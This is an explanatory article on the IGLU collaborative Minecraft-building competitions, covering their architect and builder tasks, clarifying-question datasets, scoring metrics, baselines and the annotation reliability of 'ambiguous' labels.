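# The IGLU collaborative-building competitions and their clarifying-question tasks

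## The architect and builder game, and why it became a competition

IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment, was a research competition on programs that follow written instructions in a block-building game and ask questions when an instruction is unclear. It ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Researchers from Microsoft, Facebook (later Meta), the University of Amsterdam, Russian institutes and elsewhere organised it. More than 55 teams used its data, according to *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024).

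In one exchange from that data, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the instruction "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally." A second worker, who had to carry it out, replied, "Which color blocks?" *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) presents the exchange as an example of an unclear instruction and the question it prompted. The first worker is the architect, who describes in words what to build. The second is the builder, who places and removes blocks and may ask questions. The competition's aim was to develop a program that could play the builder.

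Both players work with the same building zone, a grid of 11 × 11 × 9 cells. Each of the 1,089 cells is empty or holds a block in one of six colours, and the arrangement of blocks at a given moment is the world state. The instruction about the four blocks is grounded, meaning its interpretation depends on the world state. "The highest block" can refer to different blocks in different world states, and it refers to no single block when two columns are equally tall. A builder who can see the zone can check which block, if any, the phrase refers to, and can find east using a compass that Mohanty and colleagues put on the ground. But the zone doesn't show which of the six colours the architect had in mind, so the builder has to guess or ask.

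### Where the game came from

The game descends from an experiment with paper maps. In 1992 the Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) released the Map Task corpus, 128 recorded conversations among 64 undergraduates at the University of Glasgow. In each conversation, two students sat across a desk, each with a map that the other could not see. The instruction giver had a route on her map, and the instruction follower had to reproduce it from the conversation alone. Some of the landmarks differed between the maps, and the experimenters told the speakers this but not where the differences were. HCRC wanted talk that was spontaneous but still controlled enough to study, and a landmark that exists on only one map reliably gives two people something to sort out. The experimenters measured performance by counting the one-centimetre squares between the giver's route and the follower's.

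*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) adapted this arrangement to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes, and called the two players architect and builder. The architect sees a target structure that the builder has to build but never sees. The architect can move around and watch the builder, but is invisible and cannot place or remove blocks. The two communicate only by text chat, and either can send a message at any time. *BAP v2* (2025), a later study of the same games, notes that architects often type while the builder is still placing blocks. The builder has 120 blocks, 20 of each colour. A game is complete when the built structure matches the target, regardless of its position in the building zone or the direction it faces.

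The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 dialogues between humans, collected from 40 student volunteers who played in sessions of an hour and a half over three weeks. Games lasted 8.55 minutes on average. Narayan-Chen and colleagues count 150 target structures, ranging from 6 to 68 blocks, while IGLU's organisers give 163 tasks for the same corpus. Architects sent an average of 22.5 messages per dialogue and builders sent 8.2. The builders' messages averaged about three words, and many were questions, such as "is it flat?" or "did I clean it up correctly?"

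When builders did not ask questions, they sometimes guessed, and a wrong guess could lead them to misplace a series of blocks before the architect intervened. For the same paper, people who had played the game classified a sample of 100 messages from human architects. Of these, 47% gave instructions, 23% corrected or clarified something, and 12% answered a question. A message could fall into more than one category.

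Narayan-Chen and colleagues expected that a program playing the builder would find it easier to word its messages than to carry out complex instructions, know when to ask a question, and understand the answer. Their 2019 experiments instead had programs write the architect's next message. The corpus is still in use, and *MDC-R* (2025) adds annotations of what the players' words refer to.

### Why Minecraft

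Researchers have studied language with toy blocks since Terry Winograd's work in the early 1970s. They could have continued with a robot and real blocks, but Narayan-Chen and colleagues say that researchers usually use simulations because experiments with robots are expensive. Minecraft also makes scoring easy because its blocks sit on a fixed grid, so a program can record each block's exact position and colour and compare the structure with the target cell by cell.

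The simulation also adds a difficulty that the table-top lacks, because its blocks can float. A player must place each Minecraft block against another block or the ground, but can then remove the neighbouring block and leave the first one floating. In the corpus, 53.6% of target structures contain floating blocks. Some architects explained how to build these step by step, including the temporary supports. Others wrote "build a floating yellow block", which is enough for an experienced player but might confuse a beginner.

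IGLU's organisers also had more practical reasons for using Minecraft. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*, the proposal for the first edition, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2021) note that tools already existed for recording games and for putting people and programs into the same world. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward and penalty, already knew Minecraft and had held competitions in it. It was also the second-best-selling video game ever, so the organisers expected a supply of willing players, whom they planned to recruit through game forums and pay in the game's own currency. That supply seems to have mattered less than they hoped, since IGLU went on to collect its instructions and questions from paid crowdworkers, who used a Minecraft-like world that runs in a web browser.

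### What the organisers wanted, and why they split it up

The 2021 proposal defines an interactive agent as one that follows instructions correctly, asks for clarification when needed, and quickly adapts newly acquired skills. Mohanty and colleagues' 2022 version adds that the agent must follow instructions correctly "in relation to the current world", which is the grounding described above.

The third ability is the least obvious, so an example helps. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019), Arthur Szlam, later one of IGLU's organisers, and his colleagues imagine a dialogue in which a player interrupts an assistant while it is building a tower and tells it to make every other block red. The assistant asks what "every other" means. The player stacks a few blocks in alternating colours, and the assistant can then follow the instruction and apply the phrase to new cases.

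Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that, given the state of the field, the whole challenge might be too complex for a reasonable end-to-end solution. They therefore divided it into tasks that researchers could study separately and later combine into a single system. They first separated the architect's role, which is teaching, from the builder's, which is learning. They then split the builder's role into a silent builder, which follows instructions and cannot ask anything, and an interactive builder, which can ask the architect for more information when it is uncertain. The proposal listed the interactive builder as the third task of the 2021 contest.

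That third task did not run. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) leave it to future competitions "due to difficulty" in their retrospective on the first edition, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. The first edition therefore lacked clarifying questions, which gave the project much of its interest. For the second edition, described in *IGLU 2022*, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022) made interactive agents the main focus and brought clarifying questions back as a language task separate from building. AIcrowd, which hosted the 2022 contest, describes the language task as independent of learning to act in the 3D world.

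This was defensible because language researchers could enter without first training a program to walk around and place blocks, which is itself a hard problem. But a team could do well at asking questions without anyone checking whether the answers led to a better structure. Neither year's competition had a separate task for the third ability.

### ClariQ, and how to score a decision to ask

The design of the language task came from ClariQ, a 2020 challenge on clarifying questions in search. Julia Kiseleva, Mohammad Aliannejadi and Mikhail Burtsev helped organise both ClariQ and IGLU. In *ConvAI3*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) consider users whose questions have more than one possible answer. A search engine can show a page of results that covers several answers, but a conversational system can give only one reply. It must therefore choose one interpretation or ask the user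 to clarify, and asking too often annoys people.

ClariQ turned this into two research questions, when to ask and what to ask. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) gives a full account of the data, which cover 298 search topics. For the first question, annotators graded every request from 1 (no need to clarify) to 4 (impossible to answer without clarifying). "What is average charitable donation?" received a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the second, a program had to pick the most suitable clarifying question from a bank of 3,304, most of them written by crowdworkers. Mohanty and colleagues believed ClariQ was the first work to study the two questions together.

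ClariQ scored the first task with precision, recall and the F1 score, and IGLU used the same measures. Suppose that 12 out of 100 instructions are ambiguous, and that a program flags 8 instructions as ambiguous and is right about 6 of them. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the ambiguous instructions that it found, 6/12 or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

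F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flags all 100 instructions as ambiguous has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.12 and its F1 only 0.21. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a program that never asks anything is right on 88 of the 100 instructions but finds none of the ambiguous ones. The 2022 building task also used F1 to score blocks. Precision was the share of blocks in the finished structure that belonged to the target, and recall was the share of the target's blocks that were in place.

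ClariQ's first task was hard by this measure. Aliannejadi and colleagues tried three classifiers. The best, built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.61 on the test requests. One built on BERT, an older model of the same kind, reached 0.43.

The programs did poorly at choosing questions. To measure how much a question helped, the researchers added it and the user's answer to the original request, searched again, and scored the top three documents from 0 to 1. The score was 0.113 with no question and 0.211 with the best question in the bank, so a well-chosen question nearly doubled it. The best program raised the score to 0.127, about 13% of the possible gain, and on a second measure of ranking, none of the programs did better than asking nothing.

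IGLU took two research questions from ClariQ: when to ask a clarifying question, and what to ask. It also adapted ClariQ's baselines, the simple reference programs that entrants tried to beat. The baseline for when to ask was a classifier built on BERT, and the one for what to ask was BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. IGLU replaced ClariQ's four grades with two labels, clear and not clear. The larger change was that IGLU's instructions referred to a world of blocks. An annotator can judge a request about worms from the words alone, but has to see the blocks to tell whether "the highest block" is ambiguous.

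The two editions overlapped only in the building task, and the builder in it could not ask questions in either year.

| Task | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Architect: write the next instruction | Ran | Did not run |
| Building from instructions, without asking | Ran, as the "silent builder" | Ran |
| Interactive builder: build and ask in one system | Planned, then left out | Did not run |
| When to ask: is this instruction clear? | Did not run | Ran |
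| What to ask: find the right question | Did not run | Ran |

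## The 2021 contest: instructing, building, and no questions yet

The organisers of the first edition framed its tasks as two questions, "How to teach?" for the architect and "How to learn?" for the builder, which could be silent or interactive. The proposal that Kiseleva and colleagues put online on 13 October 2021 still included the interactive builder, but the contest had already been running without it for eleven weeks.

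IGLU's call for participation, which advertised workshops for 9 and 10 September, offered only an architect task and a builder task, each with prizes of $5,000, $1,500 and $500. The organisers had probably dropped the interactive builder before most teams began work.

In their retrospective, Kiseleva and colleagues say the interactive task was left out because it was difficult, but they don't say what was difficult about it. Their plans for later years include "specifying task for the interactive builder", which suggests that the task was not yet fully defined. A builder that asks questions also needs someone to answer them, and training a program can take millions of steps, far more than any person could answer questions for. Another program would have to play the architect, and the architect track gives some idea of how well programs could do that in 2021.

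### Writing the architect's next message

Programs in the architect track had to write the architect's next message in a recorded game between two people, rather than play a whole game. The organisers stopped each recording at a point where the human architect spoke next, and gave the program the target structure, the blocks already in place and the conversation so far. A suitable message might give an instruction, correct a mistake or answer the builder's question.

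The organisers scored each message by how closely it matched what the human architect had written. One measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many of the program's words and word sequences also appear in the human text. BLEU-1 uses single words, while BLEU-4 combines sequences of one to four words. Narayan-Chen and colleagues, whose 2019 paper supplied the task and its baselines, give "place another red left of the green" as an example of a message. If a program wrote "place a red block right of the green" instead, five of its eight words would appear in the human message, for a BLEU-1 of 62.5 out of 100, but a builder who followed it would put the block on the wrong side.

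The second measure compares only keywords that matter to the game, one category at a time, such as colours. It computes the precision and recall of the program's keywords against the human's, counting synonyms as matches. In the example, both messages reduce to "red green" for colours, so precision and recall are perfect. For spatial relations, one message reduces to "left" and the other to "right", so both scores are zero. The published scores pool these counts over all the test messages.

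The simpler baseline used one neural network to read the conversation and another to write the next message word by word. It had no information about the blocks. The fuller baseline added counts of the blocks that still had to be placed or removed to match the target. It first lined up the built structure with the target in the ways that left the fewest blocks to change. For each of the six colours, it then counted the blocks to place, the blocks the builder could place immediately, and the blocks to remove, giving 18 numbers. It repeated these counts for each of the 27 cells in and around the location of the builder's last action, to give the network some information about position.

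The keyword columns below give precision and recall, in per cent.

| Baseline | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Colours | Spatial relations | Dialogue words | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 15.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 19.3 | 11.8 / 11.1 |
| With block counts | 15.7 | 2.9 | 14.9 / 28.7 | 8.7 / 8.7 | 18.5 / 19.9 | 13.5 / 14.4 |

The block counts helped the program name the right colours but hardly changed its use of words such as "left". Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that the fuller baseline "definitely leaves room for improvement", but they later reported that no team in the 2021 contest beat it.

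The scoring may be part of the problem. There are many good ways to describe the next step, but BLEU counts only matches with the words one particular person used. Narayan-Chen and colleagues also had three experienced players judge messages for 100 moments from the test games. The players rated 14% of the simpler baseline's messages fully correct, against 25% for the fuller one and 89% for the human architects. BLEU-1 rose by only 0.4 points between the two baselines, although the improvement was obvious to people. A team could perhaps have built a better architect without getting a better score. But even the fuller baseline was a poor architect, since the players found 32% of its messages entirely wrong. Asking it questions would often have left a builder worse off.

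### What the silent builder had to do

In the building track, the program received a conversation between a human architect and a human builder and had to reproduce the resulting structure. The conversation could include the human builder's clarifying questions and the architect's replies. The program could use those replies, but it could not ask questions of its own.

The program received less information during evaluation than was available during training. The training environment supplied the program's exact position, the contents of every cell in the building zone and the target structure. The evaluation version, according to IGLU's documentation, supplied only the conversation, the number of blocks left in each colour, a compass reading and a 64 × 64 pixel image from the builder's point of view. The compass was necessary because the zone looks the same in every direction. The program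 had to work out from the image which blocks were standing and where.

Teams could choose whether their builder used the controls of a human player, stepped from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, or flew freely through the zone. In every case it could also place blocks, break them and switch to another colour.

The organisers wrote a simple architect simulator for training. They split each recorded conversation into a queue of sub-goals, such as "in about the middle, build a column five tall". When a separate matching model classified a sub-goal as finished, the simulator issued the next. The simulator's instructions were fixed, and it could not answer questions about them.

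The environment rewarded the builder after each change to the blocks. It compared the built structure with the target in every horizontal position and in every rotation about the vertical axis, and kept the alignment with the most matching blocks. The builder could thus work anywhere in the zone. The rewards were:

- +2 if the change increased the number of matching blocks
- −2 if the change reduced it
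- −1 for placing a block that left the number unchanged
- +1 for removing a block that left the number unchanged

These four values follow a single rule. Let M be the number of matching blocks under the best alignment, and B the number of blocks standing. Each reward equals three times the change in M minus the change in B. For a correctly placed block, for example, that is 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. If the builder starts from an empty zone, its total reward is therefore

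total reward = 3M − B

with M and B taken at the end of the episode. A perfect copy of a 10-block target earns 20 points, whatever the order of the steps, and a builder gains nothing by placing and removing the same block over and over.

### Three scores and four baselines

Kiseleva and colleagues defined three scores, each an average over N evaluation episodes. The reward score averages the total reward per episode. The success score is the share of episodes in which the builder finished its subtask completely. The completion rate, which they report for the leading entries, gives credit for partial work:

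completion rate = (1/N) × Σ (1 − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the normalised Hamming distance between the target and the built structure in episode i, which is the number of places where they differ divided by some fixed size. The retrospective does not give the divisor, but the scores indicate that it was much smaller than the 1,089 cells of the building zone, perhaps the number of blocks in the target. The average target in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus has 23.5 blocks, so with a divisor of 1,089, a builder that left the zone empty would differ from such a target in about 2% of the cells and score 0.98, whereas the best entries scored below 0.4.

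The organisers supplied four baselines. Two of them, APE-X and Rainbow, learn to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring. They took the grid of blocks as input and managed only the simplest structures, such as a five-block L. IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the environment at once, worked from images and did better, placing about 12 blocks of an 18-block target correctly after 20 million training steps. Dreamer performed about as well after 2 million steps. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and practises inside that model, so it needs less experience in the environment itself.

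This difference mattered because the 2021 environment was slow. It ran on Malmo, a research platform built on the full Minecraft game. In their plans for the 2022 edition, Kiseleva and colleagues said the rebuilt environment ran at 4,000 steps a second with images, 20 times as fast as the old one, which implies about 200 steps a second in 2021. At that rate, a single copy would take about 28 hours to run 20 million steps and under three hours to run 2 million.

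The organisers trained each of the four baselines on a single target structure. A baseline could therefore ignore the conversation and still build the right thing, so none of them showed that a program could follow instructions. A builder for the contest had to make whatever structure the conversation described. The building zone has 1,089 cells with seven possible states each, which allows 7 to the power of 1,089 arrangements.

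### A random agent in first place

The building track drew 37 registered participants and 96 submissions. The team Hybrid Intelligence came first with a completion rate of 0.365, and NeuroAI came second with 0.34.

NeuroAI's entry attempted the whole task, in three stages:

1. A language model read the conversation and predicted the goal grid, meaning which block belonged in which cell. The team used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only a new output layer.
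2. A second network compressed the builder's view into a short numerical summary. The team had trained it beforehand on images from episodes of random play.
3. A policy, the part that chooses actions, used the predicted grid to pick out the relevant parts of the summarised view and then decided what to do. The team trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on an enlarged set of tasks in an order they had designed.

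Hybrid Intelligence started from an agent that acted at random and changed only how it chose colours. A classifier listed the colours that the conversation called for. Whenever the agent was about to switch colour, it took one from this list with probability 1 − ε and otherwise kept its random choice, in case the classifier had missed a colour. The agent made no other use of the conversation, so it moved, placed blocks and broke them at random, regardless of words like "row", "five" or "left".

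An agent like this should not win a contest in following instructions, and the organisers later identified a reason why it could. In 2021 they had scored each episode by its best moment. Kiseleva and colleagues explain in the 2022 proposal that they had taken the maximum of the metric over all time steps, and that this favoured certain kinds of behaviour, with uniformly random action as their example. The formula in the retrospective leaves this step out. With it, the completion rate becomes

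completion rate = (1/N) × Σ maxₜ (1 − ρᵢₜ)

where ρᵢₜ is the distance in episode i at time step t.

Suppose the target is a row of five red blocks. A random agent places two red blocks side by side early on, then scatters thirty more around the zone. The score is based on the best match reached at any point, so the later blocks don't lower it. A builder that constantly changes the blocks therefore gets many chances at a good match and is not penalized for bad ones. Knowing when to stop gives no advantage.

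The freedom to build anywhere probably helped too. If the completion rate allowed the same shifts and rotations as the reward, a red block anywhere on the ground would match part of the red row, while a blue one would not. An agent could then earn some credit by choosing the right colour, even without knowing where to build. That would explain why an agent could do so well with a list of colours, though the retrospective gives no score for a purely random agent, which would show how much the list added.

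For 2022 the organisers scored only the final state of the building zone. According to the documentation for IGLU's *NeurIPS 2022* baseline agent, a random agent reached a block F1 of 0.039, against 0.258 for the baseline, which read the instructions. These scores are not comparable with those of 2021 because the tasks, the environment and the metric had all changed.

The metric may be only part of the explanation. NeuroAI's design could also fail in more ways. If the first stage predicted the wrong grid from the conversation, a policy that followed it exactly would build the wrong structure. Even when the prediction was right, a policy working from a 64 × 64 picture could misplace blocks. The difference of 0.025 is also small, and the retrospective gives no margin of error for it.

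### The judges' verdict

In the call for participation, the organizers had promised to deploy the three best agents in each task for human evaluation. In the end, Kiseleva and colleagues had three judges compare only two agents, the best from Hybrid Intelligence and the best from NeuroAI. Each trial began partway through a game, with part of the conversation and the corresponding blocks. The last message was an instruction that had not yet been carried out. The judges read it, watched a video of each agent's response without knowing which agent was which, and voted for the agent that did better.

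Hybrid Intelligence received an average vote rate of 0.88. The organisers took this as confirmation of the automatic ranking. It is also evidence against the idea that NeuroAI lost only through a quirk of the score, because the judges watched the agents' behaviour and strongly preferred the random one. They may have been responding to colour, which is easy to check in a short video, but the retrospective does not record their reasons or how many instructions they saw.

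The figure for agreement is hard to interpret. Kiseleva and colleagues report a "Krippendorff's disagreement score of 0.56". Krippendorff's usual statistic, alpha, measures agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If 0.56 is the alpha, the judges agreed moderately well. If it is the ratio inside the brackets, as the word "disagreement" suggests, alpha is only 0.44. Either way, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, but only about which of two agents was better. They had to vote for one even if they thought both had failed to follow the instruction.

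## How the instructions and questions were collected

IGLU's organisers collected two datasets. The multi-turn dataset dates from the 2021 edition and contains whole games, in which architects and builders took turns until they finished a target structure. For 2022 they added the single-turn dataset, which is about ten times as large and contains separate instructions. A second worker judged whether each instruction was clear enough to carry out. Both of the 2022 language tasks used the single-turn dataset.

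### A building game in a web browser

The students who played for the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus needed a special Minecraft client, and Mohanty and colleagues point out that this confined the collection to laboratories. IGLU's tool runs in a web browser, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could play without installing anything. It uses the voxel world (a three-dimensional grid whose cells are called voxels) of CraftAssist, a toolkit for developing assistants in Minecraft. A form beside the world shows the rules of the task and has a box for an instruction or a question. Workers could walk, jump, and place or remove blocks in the usual building zone.

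Words such as "left" depend on where a person is standing, and the architect and the builder saw the world at different times. The compass on the ground let architects write "east" instead. Architects also had to say whether their instruction assumed a view facing north, south, east or west, or looking down from above. The tool then gave the builder the same view before showing the instruction. In an instruction that begins "Facing South remove the rightmost purple block", "rightmost" therefore refers to the same side for both people.

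In the earlier corpus, two people played a whole game together. On Mechanical Turk, a worker took one turn and left, and the tool saved the game world for the next worker. Mohanty and colleagues call this asynchronous turn-taking in their 2024 paper. Nobody had to wait for a partner to reply, and many structures could be built at once. The tool stopped workers from playing both architect and builder for the same structure, but they could change roles between structures. In one example from the paper, five workers completed a single structure.

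This made the collection faster but probably made the games less like conversations. A builder who asked a question might never see the reply, because someone else could take the builder's next turn. Two people who play a whole game together can also agree on a name for part of the structure and keep using it, which is harder for a series of strangers.

In all, 230 workers took part and were paid $15 an hour. The tool recorded their instructions and questions, the builder's position and gaze direction, and the blocks at the end of each turn, and it logged every movement and block change. According to IGLU's description of the data, the game records also contain time stamps, the conversation so far and the builder's remaining blocks. In the 2022 proposal, Kiseleva and colleagues suggest using the logs to train building programs by imitation.

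### Whole games, counted two ways

A multi-turn game began with an empty building zone and ended when an architect marked the structure complete. The games used 31 target structures from Narayan-Chen and colleagues' corpus.

Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, labelled these structures by the skills they demand:

- 7 are flat, with every block on the ground.
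- 27 are "flying", meaning that the builder has to remove some blocks in order to finish.
- 25 are tall, so the builder has to climb to reach the top.
- 6 have blocks that touch diagonally.
- 6 are "tricky", with hidden blocks or a required order of building.

The label counts don't fit the definitions. A structure can have more than one label, but a flat structure has every block on the ground, so it can't also be flying or tall. Yet 7 of the 31 structures are labeled flat and 27 are labeled flying, so at least three must have both labels. Either the definitions are loose or some of the labels are wrong. Even so, floating blocks seem to be more common here than in the full corpus, where about half of the targets have them.

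The organisers' papers also report different sizes for the dataset. The 2022 retrospective by Kiseleva and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Mohanty and colleagues give one set of figures, and the 2024 paper gives another.

| | 2022 and 2023 papers | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Completed games | 47 | 127 |
| Median length of a game | 59 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Messages | 871 "utterances" | 811 "instructions" |
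| Average length of a message | 19.32 words | 19.32 words |
| Clarifying questions | 126 | 126 |

None of the papers explains the change. If the organisers had added 80 games after 2023, the number of messages should have risen by several hundred, but it fell by 60. The number of questions stayed the same, as did the average length to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that both sets of figures describe the same messages, which the organisers later divided into shorter games.

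The pace of play fits this explanation. In the earlier figures, a game has about 18.5 messages and lasts 59 minutes, or about three minutes per message. In the later ones, it has about 6.4 messages and lasts 16 minutes, or two and a half minutes per message. The 2024 paper reports an average of 14 turns per game, or 1,778 turns over 127 games. If half of those were the architect's, there would be about 890 instructions, which is close to both reported totals, 871 and 811. These totals differ in only one digit, so one of them may be a typing error. The 2024 paper uses 811 consistently, since its total of 8,947 utterances is the sum of 811 and the 8,136 instructions in the single-turn dataset.

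The number of questions per game is therefore uncertain. Mohanty and colleagues give an average of 2, but 126 questions in 127 games is about 1 per game, and 126 in 47 games is about 2.7. Comparing questions with messages is safer, and by either count there was about one question for every six or seven messages.

### One minute of building, then a description

Workers found it difficult to write instructions for a given target structure, as Mohanty and colleagues reported in 2023, and whole games were slow to collect. For the single-turn dataset, the organisers dropped the target and let people build what they liked. The procedure had five steps:

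1. The tool loaded a partly built structure from the multi-turn dataset.
2. A worker added or removed blocks freely for one minute.
3. The same worker described the changes in words, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
4. A second worker saw the starting world and the description, and decided whether the instruction was clear.
5. If it was clear, the second worker carried it out. If not, the second worker had to write a clarifying question.

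The first worker plays the architect, but builds first and writes the instruction afterwards. This is useful because every instruction then comes with a target structure, the world as the first worker left it. It may also encourage omissions, since people who have just placed four green blocks, and can still see them, may not notice that they forgot to write "green".

The organisers ran the last two steps as a separate round, after they had collected and cleaned the instructions. In cleaning, they removed instructions that were not in English or had fewer than five words, along with the work of people who kept submitting the same instruction. In the second round, they warned workers who marked an instruction unclear without asking a question, and discarded those submissions. They also checked the questions by hand and, according to Mohanty and colleagues, blocked workers who kept asking similar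 ones.

This left 8,136 instructions, averaging about 18 words each. The second workers marked 1,056 of them, or 12.98%, as ambiguous. The organisers divided the data into a training set, from which programs learn, and a test set for scoring them.

| | Instructions | Clear | Ambiguous | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 6,843 | 5,951 | 892 | 13.04% |
| Test set | 1,293 | 1,129 | 164 | 12.68% |
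| Total | 8,136 | 7,080 | 1,056 | 12.98% |

The training and test sets have nearly the same share of ambiguous instructions. Clear instructions outnumber ambiguous ones by almost seven to one, which affects how to interpret the classifiers' scores.

### What the second workers asked

Most of the questions fall into four kinds. Mohanty and colleagues give an example of each but don't say how many there were.

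| The question is about | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally." | "Which color blocks?" |
| Direction or position | "break three blue blocks and place two green ones." | "Where do I place two green ones?" |
| Number | "Built yellow blocks across the north." | "How many yellow blocks should be built?" |
| Which blocks to change | "Destroy the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side." | "Which three of the four stacked red blocks" should go? |

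The first three instructions each leave out a colour, a place or a number, so a reader can find the gap without seeing the world. The fourth sounds complete and becomes ambiguous only when the builder looks at the east side and finds a stack of four red blocks instead of three. A program that reads only the text could not detect this ambiguity.

Another instruction reads "facing north and purple green blocks will arrange on one by one", and the second worker asked where exactly to place the blocks. The problem there is more that the sentence is hard to understand than that a detail is missing. In another case, the supposed question was a complaint: "Which side I need to make the rectangle is not clear."

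An instruction can also have several gaps, each of which could prompt a reasonable question. In response to "Destroy 2 purple blocks and then build 3 green blocks diagonally", a worker asked which two purple blocks to destroy, but could equally have asked where the diagonal should start or which way it should run. Mohanty and colleagues note that the single-turn method can collect several questions for the same instruction, but the dataset has only one for each of the 1,056 ambiguous instructions.

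This makes it difficult to score a program by comparing its question with the recorded one. *MM-IGLU*, which later extended the 2022 competition data with images and written descriptions of the worlds, discusses the limits of scoring by matching text and adds a benchmark based on human judgement.

### What the label "ambiguous" measures

A single worker decided each label in the single-turn dataset. To see how much the labels depend on the worker, Mohanty and colleagues compared three people's annotations of 100 randomly chosen instructions. Agreement was only "fair" as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. They do not give the value, but on a commonly used scale "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

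With three annotators and two labels, alpha works as follows. Suppose that 39 of the 300 labels, or 13%, are "unclear", the same share as in the whole dataset. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels picked at random from the 300 differ:

expected disagreement = 2 × 39 × 261 / (300 × 299) ≈ 0.227

The observed disagreement is how often two annotators give different labels to the same instruction. Suppose they do so for 16 instructions out of 100 on average. Then

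α = 1 − 0.16 / 0.227 ≈ 0.30

which is in the middle of the "fair" range. These annotators agree on 84% of the instructions, which sounds good. But most instructions are clear, so they would agree on about 77% even if they assigned the same share of "unclear" labels at random.

The same example shows how uncertain an individual "ambiguous" label is. On average, one annotator marks 13 of the 100 instructions as unclear. About half of the 16 disagreements with a second annotator, or 8, are instructions that only the first marked as unclear, so the second confirms only about 5 of the 13, or 38%. Over the whole "fair" range, the figure would be between 31% and 48%. These percentages rest on a small sample of 100 instructions and assume that 13% of its labels were "unclear", but they suggest that a second person would have called most of the dataset's ambiguous instructions clear.

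ClariQ's annotators agreed much more closely about search requests, with a kappa of 0.78. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that judging an ambiguous instruction can be highly subjective, and add that people may notice different gaps in the same instruction. Some of the disagreement may also come from workers who read the instruction or looked at the blocks too quickly, but the agreement figure doesn't show how much.

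*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) offers further evidence that questions depend on more than the wording. It finds no strong correlation between ambiguous language and the questions people ask in dialogues between human architects and builders. Builders typically asked when they were unsure what the task required, for instance which way a row should run. Some interrupted a series of instructions to propose the pattern they thought the architect had in mind, which can happen even when the instruction is clear.

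The effort each choice required may also have influenced the labels, though this is an inference. Workers who marked an instruction clear then had to move around the zone and place the blocks, while those who marked it unclear had to write a question, which took about 12 words on average. Asking was probably quicker for long instructions, so a worker in a hurry might have preferred it. But questions received no reply, and the organisers blocked people whose questions were too similar. A worker could instead guess the missing colour, build something and move on. These workers didn't have to rebuild after a bad guess or deal with a player annoyed by an unnecessary question, as they would in a real game.

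It's hard to say which of these pressures was stronger. The 13% share of ambiguous instructions is close to the rate of questions in the multi-turn games, where an architect could reply. This suggests that the new procedure did not change workers' behaviour much, but the evidence is weak because the instructions were also different.

A "clear" label also shows only that the second worker was willing to build, not that they built the right thing. The organisers could have found hidden ambiguities or mistakes by comparing the second worker's structure with the first worker's, but Mohanty and colleagues describe no such check. An unknown number of the 7,080 clear instructions may therefore have misled the people who followed them.

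Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the gaps themselves. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) used some building instructions that deliberately left out a colour or a number. One instruction was to stack four green blocks and then stack blue blocks to their right, with no number given for the blue ones. Three language models, one each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, generated 168 questions in total, and all but four were about the missing detail. The researchers could judge the questions with confidence because they knew what they had removed. But planted gaps are likely to be cleaner than natural ones. Like ordinary instructions, IGLU's include garbled sentences, miscounted stacks and several omissions at once.

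### Questions without answers

For the 2022 language task, AIcrowd released a table of training examples, a list of questions and a folder of starting worlds. Each row of the table has the following fields:

- an identifier for the game
- the location of the file with the starting world
- the instruction
- whether the second worker found it clear
- the clarifying question, if there was one
- the identifiers of that question and of others for a program to rank it against

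The data has no field for answers because the instructions and questions were collected in separate rounds. By the time a second worker asked a question, the person who wrote the instruction had finished the task and left. On its page, AIcrowd suggests giving the builder the original instruction "and its clarification", but a question such as "Which color blocks?" gives the builder no new information without a reply.

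IGLU's single-turn dataset therefore cannot show whether asking a question would have prevented a mistake or made no difference. To measure that, someone would have to answer the question, let a builder continue, and compare the result with what a builder achieves without the answer. ClariQ allowed this kind of comparison for search because its data included users' answers.

Some of the answers could be recovered from the first worker's actions, which are included in the full single-turn dataset. A researcher could look up which colour the first worker used for the four blocks, or which three red blocks disappeared. This would provide the facts a builder needed, but not the reply the architect would have written. The researcher could also separate questions about missing information from questions that the instruction and the starting world already answered. It would still be unknown what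 a second worker would have built with the answer.

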